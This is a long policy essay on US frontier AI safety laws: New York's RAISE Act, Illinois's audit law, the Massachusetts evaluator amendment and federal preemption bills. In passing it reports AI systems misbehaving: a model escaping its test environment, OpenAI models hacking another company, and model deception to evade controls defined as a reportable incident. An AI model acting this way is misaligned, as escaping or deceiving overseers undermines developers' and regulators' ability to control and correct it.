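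In December, Governor Kathy Hochul's office crossed out the entire RAISE Act and replaced it with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. A source quoted in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* summed up the message as "Take it or leave it". Legislative leaders would not accept an unaltered copy of SB 53, and people close to the talks expected a veto if Hochul did not compromise, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*. A veto would also have been awkward for Hochul, who was seeking re-election, because the bill was popular. She signed it on December 19, after the sponsors won back part of what she had removed.

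| Term | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
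| What triggers a report | Evidence of an increased risk of harm | A definite incident | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Safety plan | Must describe many measures "in detail" | California's wording | Must describe measures "in detail" |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change from computing costs to revenue exempts well-funded laboratories with no products to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, a startup thought to be training large models. Hochul's proposal also removed a clause on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The sponsors had included the clause to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

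Bores and Gounardes introduced the agreed amendment on January 8, 2026. At 455 lines, it was more than twice as long as the law it replaced. If the legislature had failed to pass it by March 19, the original law would have taken effect, including its fines and release ban. The sponsors could therefore have gotten their original bill by letting the deadline pass, but they did not. Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators who missed the deadline would not be doing their jobs. The sponsors also had a practical reason to keep their word, because a governor cheated once would probably veto the next bill instead of bargaining over it. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

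It is fairly clear that Hochul's office demanded California's wording, since Gounardes confirmed it, but less clear why. Companies had been urging her to follow SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, argued publicly that matching California would create a national standard. Yet Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language in its talks with legislators, and that Hochul went further than the group had asked.

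Both sides had raised money for her campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000, while Samuels and the investor Ron Conway, a backer of the super PAC then attacking Bores, helped her raise money in San Francisco. One source guessed that the super PAC had frightened her. Her spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions.

### Did New York end up with a stronger law?

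The sponsors said New York's law goes further than California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists the added protections, including a shorter reporting deadline, more detailed safety plans and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can issue regulations, and developers will fund it through fees. Bores said that New York had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling", quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

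Critics say the rewrite removed the law's power to prevent harm. A hacker who steals the weights of a model that normally refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon may be able to remove the refusals. Under the June bill, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours, while the authorities might still be able to act. Under the amended law, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. California had made the same change a few months earlier, and New York needed to copy only 12 lines to adopt it. Gounardes had written his bill to avoid this flaw, but he could not persuade Hochul's office.

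The law is stronger than SB 53 in several ways, and its sponsors mostly make that comparison. Critics mostly compare it with the bill that passed in June. It is much weaker than that bill, above all because a company may now release a model that fails its own safety tests.

The San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions copied into New York's law matched the text of California's SB 53 by about 95 percent. The figure covers only those provisions, which naturally match their source because they were copied. It confirms that the drafters worked from SB 53, but it doesn't measure how differently the two laws will work. Changing 15 days to 72 hours, for example, hardly affects the percentage but could matter a great deal in an emergency.

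The newspaper also called the California law "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", which goes slightly too far. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely follows the definitions in the other two states' laws. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt, as long as this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. All three laws also make large developers publish their safety plans in advance. Still, the critics are right about stolen weights, probably the case where an early warning would be most useful.

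The amended law adds less for the largest developers than its length suggests, because SB 53 already bound them. Lapowsky noted that copying SB 53 would mainly let a second attorney general punish violations. The new office may matter more in the long run because it can issue regulations without going back to the legislature, a power that California's attorney general lost during the bargaining over SB 53.

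### OpenAI's liability shield in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer had to publish a safety plan and would lose the protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that the bill had no way to enforce the plan.

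The shield could have had the strange effect of protecting a developer because its model harmed more people. If a developer carelessly overlooked a fault and its model helped to injure 90 people, the victims could sue under ordinary law. If the same fault injured 110, the company would be protected, because carelessness is less serious than recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law typically ignores the state of mind of whoever causes harm through highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

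Anthropic called SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability, a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and created a system for reporting incidents. That bill would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The law that Illinois eventually passed contains neither the liability shield nor a new right for victims to sue.

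In May OpenAI withdrew its support for SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic also backed. OpenAI had already favored matching state laws in April, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting "aligned frameworks" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws become the basis of a national standard. SB 315 suited that plan because it resembled laws that OpenAI already had to follow or soon would. The liability shield in SB 3444 had little chance of passing, according to the experts Munis consulted, and it made OpenAI look as though it was preparing excuses.

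### The audit comes back

SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the audit works. Each year a large developer hires an outside auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency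 management agency.

California had dropped a similar duty from SB 53 the year before. It is harder to establish what happened in New York. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it under industry influence, whereas Dougherty reports that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough. Lapowsky's detailed comparison of the June bill with Hochul's proposal does not mention an audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois unique in requiring one.

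Most of the technology industry's trade groups opposed the audit requirement, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised similar objections. The NYU centre replied that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop methods, and that a legal duty will create demand for auditors.

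The centre also replied that the audit requires little. An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, not whether the promise was good enough. This avoids many of the subjective judgements that TechNet feared, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A framework that says a company "may" consult outside experts, for example, is almost impossible to violate. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape SB 315, acknowledged when Pritzker signed the bill that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous. He wanted outside evaluators to judge the risk itself, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for a requirement of that kind less than three weeks later.

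### What the Massachusetts text requires

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold's first bill, S.37, set penalties at 5 to 15 percent of a model's training costs, according to BillTrack50. In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, a committee replaced S.37 with the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), which resembled California's law in its title and definitions. By July 2026 Finegold's provisions were part of a large economic development bill that also dealt with duplexes, happy hour and liquor licences. The maximum first penalty for a model that cost $1 billion to train had fallen from $150 million to $1 million.

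The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178*, the text that reached the Senate floor, was still close to SB 53. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general could seek penalties. The Senate added the far-reaching part during the debate, when it adopted an amendment from Senator Rush. The wording is in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

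The amendment would first require a large developer to publish a report, at least every 180 days, on the catastrophic risks of its models, including any unreleased models that it uses internally and that are materially more capable than those it has released. The report would have to include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

The developer would then have to hire an outside evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report, and an evaluation would have to take place at least every 120 days. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to the evaluator's questions. The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk, examine how far the models can automate AI research, and state whether it disagrees with anything in the developer's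 report. It would publish the findings itself, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. A separate annual audit, similar to the one in Illinois, would check whether the developer had complied with the law.

Several clauses address the risk that evaluators will favor the developers that pay them. Evaluators could not depend financially on the developer, and they would have to disclose their funding to the attorney general before starting work. The attorney general would set standards for their qualifications, explore licensing them and, if the legislature provides money, help to fund them from other sources. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, which would make it riskier for an evaluator to build a business on lenient reports.

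However, the state could not use an evaluator's findings to stop a release (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Even if an evaluator concluded that a model might help someone kill thousands of people, the company could lawfully keep it on the market as long as it had followed its own framework. The proposal is stricter about outside scrutiny than Illinois's law, but it would restrict developers much less than SB 1047 would have.

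### Why the proposal is stuck

Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile their versions of the economic development bill since July 30. The House passed its version 148 to 2 without any provisions on frontier AI. A House member had proposed an amendment to add the same chapter of law, but the final House text did not include it. Finegold is one of the Senate's three negotiators, so he can defend the proposal in the talks.

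*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the talks were still going on as of December 3, 2026. Michael Rodrigues, who chairs the Senate's budget committee, was optimistic, but his counterpart in the House said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation. Any bill unfinished when the session ends on January 5, 2027 will die. The AI bill's text sets January 1 as the start date for evaluations, so lawmakers may need to change that date even if they reach a deal.

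Governor Maura Healey could also remove the AI section without vetoing the rest. MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) explains that the governor can veto individual sections because the bill involves borrowing. Healey left frontier AI out of the economic development bill she originally filed, and she has been trying to attract AI companies to the state. Like Hochul, she can remove the strictest terms and still claim credit for the rest of a popular bill, but unlike Hochul, she doesn't have to negotiate a replacement.

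### The case for uniform rules

OpenAI wants Massachusetts to adopt the Illinois law instead. Donnie Fowler, who leads its work on state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is. A car inspector tests the brakes against the state's standard, whereas an Illinois auditor would check whether a developer had followed a safety plan that the developer wrote.

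The general argument for uniformity is reasonable, since every state has its own forms, fees, offices and definitions, and staff who prepare nearly identical documents for several states could be doing more useful work. Illinois's SB 315 applies this argument within the state by barring cities from regulating frontier models. The state will also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, including rules on audits. Niedermeyer argued that the federal government is better placed to lead on frontier safety because it has the resources, expertise and institutions. Moberg (2026) reported in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* that Finegold also thinks AI regulation should be a federal priority, though he wants states to act in the meantime.

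The argument for uniform rules is stronger when state laws conflict than when some are just stricter than others. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, so it can comply in every state by following the shortest deadline. The laws would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, but their main duties don't seem to clash in that way. Uniformity also doesn't settle how strict the common rule should be. For example, every state could copy Massachusetts, but that is presumably not the uniform standard OpenAI wants.

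OpenAI objects more specifically that frequent evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators are worried about. The amendment doesn't require an evaluation before each release, so it would not delay a product directly. It could cause delays indirectly, since the engineers who prepare a model for release would also have to answer evaluators' questions, and a company might hold back a model while it waits for a report. Few organisations can do this work, and at least three evaluations a year for every large developer might be more than they can manage at first.

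Anthropic, by contrast, called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", as Ryan reported. Its support may well be sincere, but the proposal would also require fewer changes from it than from some of its rivals. It had introduced regular risk reports of its own in February 2026, and by October it had given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Its position was also not entirely consistent, because the federal bill it was circulating in October would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation, the part of the Massachusetts text that makes it stricter than the others.

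### Ceilings, floors and copied text

One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and was about to become the ceiling. The remark suggests that companies generally oppose a bill until it passes, then defend it by arguing that other states should require no more than it does. Advocates treat each new law as a minimum for the next state.

OpenAI's conduct fits this fairly well. It opposed SB 53 in 2025, but by April 2026 it wanted other states to align with that law. In May it endorsed the slightly stricter Illinois law, and in August it presented that law as the model for Massachusetts. The trade groups' conduct also fits, since the audits they opposed in Illinois went beyond what California required. On the other side, Bores and Gounardes called SB 53 a floor, and Wisor was asking for more on the day Illinois's law was signed.

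A company could behave like this without any grand strategy, because these laws regulate developers wherever their customers live. Let C(s) be the yearly cost of meeting a standard of strictness s, and suppose that a company already has to meet standard s₁ in one state. If another state adopts standard s₂, the extra cost is

C(max(s₁, s₂)) − C(s₁)

which is zero when the new standard is no stricter than the old one. Leaving aside paperwork and the risk of being sued by a second attorney general, a copied law costs the company nothing, so it can afford to endorse one. Anything stricter costs it money. Advocates face the reverse of this, since another copy of a law that already binds the company gains them little and they have to ask for more. Privacy laws work differently, as Lapowsky points out, because a state without one leaves its residents with no rights at all. Copying a weak privacy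 law can therefore still help people.

This reasoning also fits Anthropic, whose voluntary measures had already raised its s₁. It may also explain governors' behavior, since a law that closely follows California's lets a governor claim to have acted on AI while imposing almost no new requirements on the companies.

Two of OpenAI's requests don't fit this pattern. In April 2026 it asked Illinois for a liability shield that would have given it more protection than existing law, which it would have had no need to do if it were content with the current ceiling. In August, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought. The accident seems to have changed its position in a way that bargaining over other states' bills does not explain.

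States do not always treat earlier laws as a minimum. When the Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026, New York and Illinois had both settled on 72 hours for incident reports, but the Senate kept California's 15 days. Advocates who treated each law as the next minimum would surely have wanted the shorter deadline. The Senate likely kept the longer one because the Massachusetts text dates from October 2025, when California's SB 53 was the only law of its kind to have been enacted, and nobody updated that clause. Much of the similarity between these laws may simply reflect convenience, since legislators have small staffs and can start from a text that has already survived lobbying, committee hearings and a governor's review.

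Agreement among experts could also produce similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks that includes international approaches and a pending bill in Michigan. Fear of federal action may have contributed in New York, since Hochul was negotiating in the same weeks that President Trump moved against state AI laws, and a state whose law matches California's is less exposed than one acting alone.

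Convenience, consensus and caution can explain why legislators copied one another, but not why OpenAI moved from opposing SB 53 to recommending laws based on it. The cost of compliance explains that better, and this explanation can be tested. If the Massachusetts text becomes law, OpenAI will have to pay for the evaluations anyway, so within a year or so it should be much less opposed to the same requirement in other states.

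## How the parties move a dispute between state and federal government

A company that can't stop a bill in California or New York can ask Congress or the president to override it. Advocates of safety laws can take an idea that has stalled in Washington to a state legislature. Political scientists call it venue shopping when the side losing in one place looks for another where its allies are stronger. In American AI policy, advocates of safety laws have won mostly in the states, while companies that dislike those laws have turned to Washington. One federal law could undo several state victories, so both sides have more at stake there.

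### A minimum or a ceiling

Most of the parties want some kind of federal standard, but they disagree about whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules. States could do so if the federal standard were a minimum, usually called a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would have given them 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk was imminent, according to Roll Call. The draft also preempted state laws on developing AI models, so New York could not have enforced its own deadline, and developers would have had 12 more days to report most incidents. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists New York's law among those that the bill would "federalize". The state's attorney general could still have gone to court,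 but only to enforce the federal standard.

If Congress had written the same deadline as a floor, New York could have kept its 72-hour deadline. Three House members proposed a floor in their November 2026 outline of the SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and one of the three, described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

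People in a state are covered by the stricter of the state and federal rules if the federal rule is a floor, and by the federal rule alone if it is a ceiling. The result is the same unless the state's rule is stricter. A ceiling stricter than every existing state law therefore weakens no protections at first. The dispute is then about laws that states have not yet passed, which makes it hard to settle with evidence.

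### The moratorium and the executive order

The first major attempt to block state AI laws offered no federal rules to replace them, and almost none existed. In 2025 Republicans, who controlled Congress, put a moratorium on these laws into their budget bill. The House passed a ten-year version, but in July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost.

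President Trump made no direct public statement during that fight, according to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. On November 18, 2025, he called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes and promised that it could protect children. Republicans considered adding a block on state laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They dropped that plan too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

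A draft White House order leaked in November, while Republicans in Congress were still considering the defence bill. It would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department would have helped choose which laws to challenge. States with such laws could also have lost federal broadband money unless they agreed not to enforce them. Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on December 11, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025).

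An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct government lawyers to challenge one in court or make the law expensive for the state to keep. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, told Duball that the Justice Department normally steps in when Congress has set a clear federal standard, but that in this case the department "would be using litigation to create one".

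The order did not stop states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted a law with stronger auditing rules the following summer. The order may have made some legislators more cautious, though New York's governor had her own reasons for weakening the bill.

Opposition to preemption only partly followed party lines. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected to Trump's plan, arguing that states protect consumers where federal rules are missing. Governors of either party also have their own powers to defend.

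In March 2026 the White House set out which powers it would leave to the states. They could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and could decide where data centres go. But they should not regulate AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The exceptions covered many of the laws that voters care about most, but not California's and New York's laws on frontier models.

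### What the Great American AI Act offered in exchange

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, the federal government would have taken on more responsibility than any state had.

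The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Twice a year, the auditors would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor only checks whether the developer kept to its own plan. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had been getting $15 million.

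Both sponsors had compromised. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium but now backed mandatory audits. Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI but now accepted broad preemption, and she said that Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had persuaded her. Pressure from the states probably also helped produce the compromise. The draft appeared shortly after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC* called the timing "probably not a coincidence". Each new state law gave companies another reason to want a federal one, which gave their allies in Congress a reason to concede more to get it.

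In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes the most careful case for such a trade. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within ten years, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because states have neither the staff nor the constitutional standing for it. An agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so he argues it should start now.

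Bullock uses the Illinois audits to show the limits of state oversight. Developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to write any. CAISI, a federal body, could have set standards and revoked the licences of auditors who ignored them. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The federal Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

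Yet Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because the preemption was too broad. Courts had never interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in a law of this kind, and he expected them to consider what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court had reasoned this way in a case about pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely. The court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate.

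A state law on chatbots and children could meet the same fate. It may formally apply to whoever offers the chatbot, but if a company can comply only by training the model differently, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock thought some of these laws were at risk, along with a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought laws on companion chatbots would survive. Trahan's office said the bill would preserve generally applicable laws on child abuse material. Because lawyers disagree this much about the clause, companies will probably test it in court, and states may hold back in the meantime.

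Bullock worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks harder to deny. He also noted that the draft did not clearly require a developer to do anything if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate. He would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones, provided it left other state rules in place.

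The draft was a compromise between its sponsors, but neither party's leaders wanted it yet. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", as quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. The industry group NetChoice liked parts of the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

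### How the FRONTIER Act changed the terms

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the six House members who had released the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the part on frontier models but narrowed the preemption. According to BillTrack50's summary, states could not impose new substantive obligations, covering transparency, audits and incident reports, on developers concerning the catastrophic risks of frontier models, but they could still protect consumers and children. This is close to the one-for-one trade Bullock had called reasonable, though it would still limit the laws that catastrophic-risk groups had fought for.

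The sponsors also gave the Secretary of Commerce a power that no state has, to order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

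That last clause looks like a response to events in June. Eight days after the draft came out, the Commerce Department had used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock called the decision an improvised licensing scheme that gave Anthropic no due process. A developer that fears such orders might well prefer a federal law that limits them, even a fairly strict one.

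Critics seem to have influenced the change to the preemption provision, since the sponsors gave way on the point most of them had attacked. Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited advice from researchers, experts and advocates in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It is harder to tell what led to the emergency power. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced system had escaped its developer's test environment that same week. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who endorsed the bill, said it was clear that the sponsors "were watching the same news as the rest of us".

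Some AI safety organisations and some companies supported the new version. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, called it the most complete federal framework so far for outside checks on frontier models. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day the sponsors introduced it, but neither had acted by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor who had called the bill "not perfect", wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

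### Calls for regulation in September 2026

By mid-September the heads of several leading developers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, were asking for federal oversight, but their companies' allies in Washington did not join them. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Companies had spent years telling politicians that regulation would hold the industry back, and some politicians still believed this after the companies' leaders had partly changed their minds.

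On September 16 ten House members from both parties, including Trahan and Obernolte, urged House leaders to act. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate. They included catastrophic-risk groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but also Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who had lost his race for Congress in June, signed as an individual.

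The letter (ARI, 2026) contained three main demands: that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards; that independent audits be compulsory; and that federal law set a minimum that states can exceed, because Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The FRONTIER Act made independent audits compulsory for the very largest developers, but it relied heavily on frameworks that developers write themselves, and it restricted the states. The coalition was broad, so it needed something that child-safety and catastrophic-risk groups both wanted, and keeping state powers was an obvious choice.

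That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill had little prospect of becoming law in 2026 because the White House was resisting much milder rules, but it made bills like the FRONTIER Act look moderate.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

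The Senate's negotiations mattered most because they involved people who could bring a bill to a vote. Majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could have challenged that decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks, so the details may have been changing as they spoke.

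The negotiators disagreed over who would test the models and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, made her own concerns public on September 9 (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

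The election five weeks away may have made agreement harder, because Democrats who expected to gain seats had little reason to give up state laws that autumn when they might get a stronger bill the next year. Republicans who wanted preemption had reason to make a deal sooner, but their president was resisting the concessions that might have secured one. Disagreement about testing alone could also have stopped the talks, and the negotiators' public statements fit both explanations.

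Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked. It would set a high bar for blocking a model and preempt state safety laws. Gold wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that the leak put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive. The timing helps to explain why, since advocates who might have welcomed Anthropic's terms a year earlier now had better offers to compare them with. In June, Obernolte had offered audits in return for preemption. By October, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had added emergency orders, and senators of both parties had discussed a power to block releases.

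### Patchwork, China and the states' head start

Supporters of preemption often warn of a patchwork of 50 different laws. The leaked draft of Trump's order cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that legislatures had introduced. But most bills never pass, and by late 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws of this type on frontier models, with much of their wording in common. Obernolte and Trahan made a better argument for preemption, based on fairness. They wrote that AI crosses state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". This is a good reason for a federal rule, but a floor would also protect people in every state, and a ceiling is needed only to satisfy companies that want a single set of duties.

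The argument about competition with China has a similar gap. Houchin said the country needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries, and Trump warned that overregulation by states threatened growth. But if safety rules slow American developers down, federal rules do so too. Someone who worries mainly about China should prefer California's law, which requires no audits, to a federal law with audits and emergency orders. The White House has been fairly consistent here, resisting strict rules at both levels. National security concerns support federal action more directly when they are about the danger of the models themselves, because states have no intelligence agencies and cannot control exports.

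Defenders of state laws reply that Congress would have had little to work with if the states had waited. Bullock found that some of the Great American AI Act's transparency provisions matched SB 53 almost word for word, and Illinois had the closest existing equivalent to the Act's audits. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, said in 2025 that states had to lead because Washington had been unable to produce suitable legislation. A three-year freeze would have stopped states from trying new ideas.

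Trahan's office answered that the freeze would expire, forcing Congress to return to the subject. But the draft's federal duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years. If Congress then failed to agree, as it often does, the federal rules would have lapsed just as the states were starting again. If only the preemption had expired, companies would have had a reason to support renewing the federal duties, since they would otherwise have faced state rules with nothing in return.

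### Who changed position

Obernolte moved furthest, from supporting a freeze with no replacement in 2025 to supporting audits in June 2026 and emergency orders in July. Cruz moved similarly, from the moratorium to talks about a legal duty to prevent catastrophe. Both changed after the 99–1 vote had shown that preemption alone could not pass, so they may have been adjusting to the likely outcome. But they also changed after Mythos, and Cruz's talks came after OpenAI's models had hacked another company, so either man could sincerely have become more worried.

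OpenAI's change of position is easier to link to its chances of success. It favoured a moratorium while Congress might pass one, and turned to the states once they were clearly going ahead with regulation. Anthropic pursued both routes at the same time, seeking strict rules in Massachusetts and federal preemption in Washington.

The advocacy groups hardly changed their terms, even though a federal law looked more likely by September. In June, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned the floor of state law into "a federal ceiling", and in September his group made much the same demand in a letter it signed. The groups could wait for a federal law because states were still passing their own.

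Trump also continued to oppose binding federal rules after the incidents and the executives' appeals. His administration was less consistent in practice, as it had restricted Fable 5 in June and some senior officials had considered requiring licences before release. An administration can resist new laws and still intervene when a particular model alarms it, and it has more freedom to choose how when no law applies.

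### The return of the federal minimum

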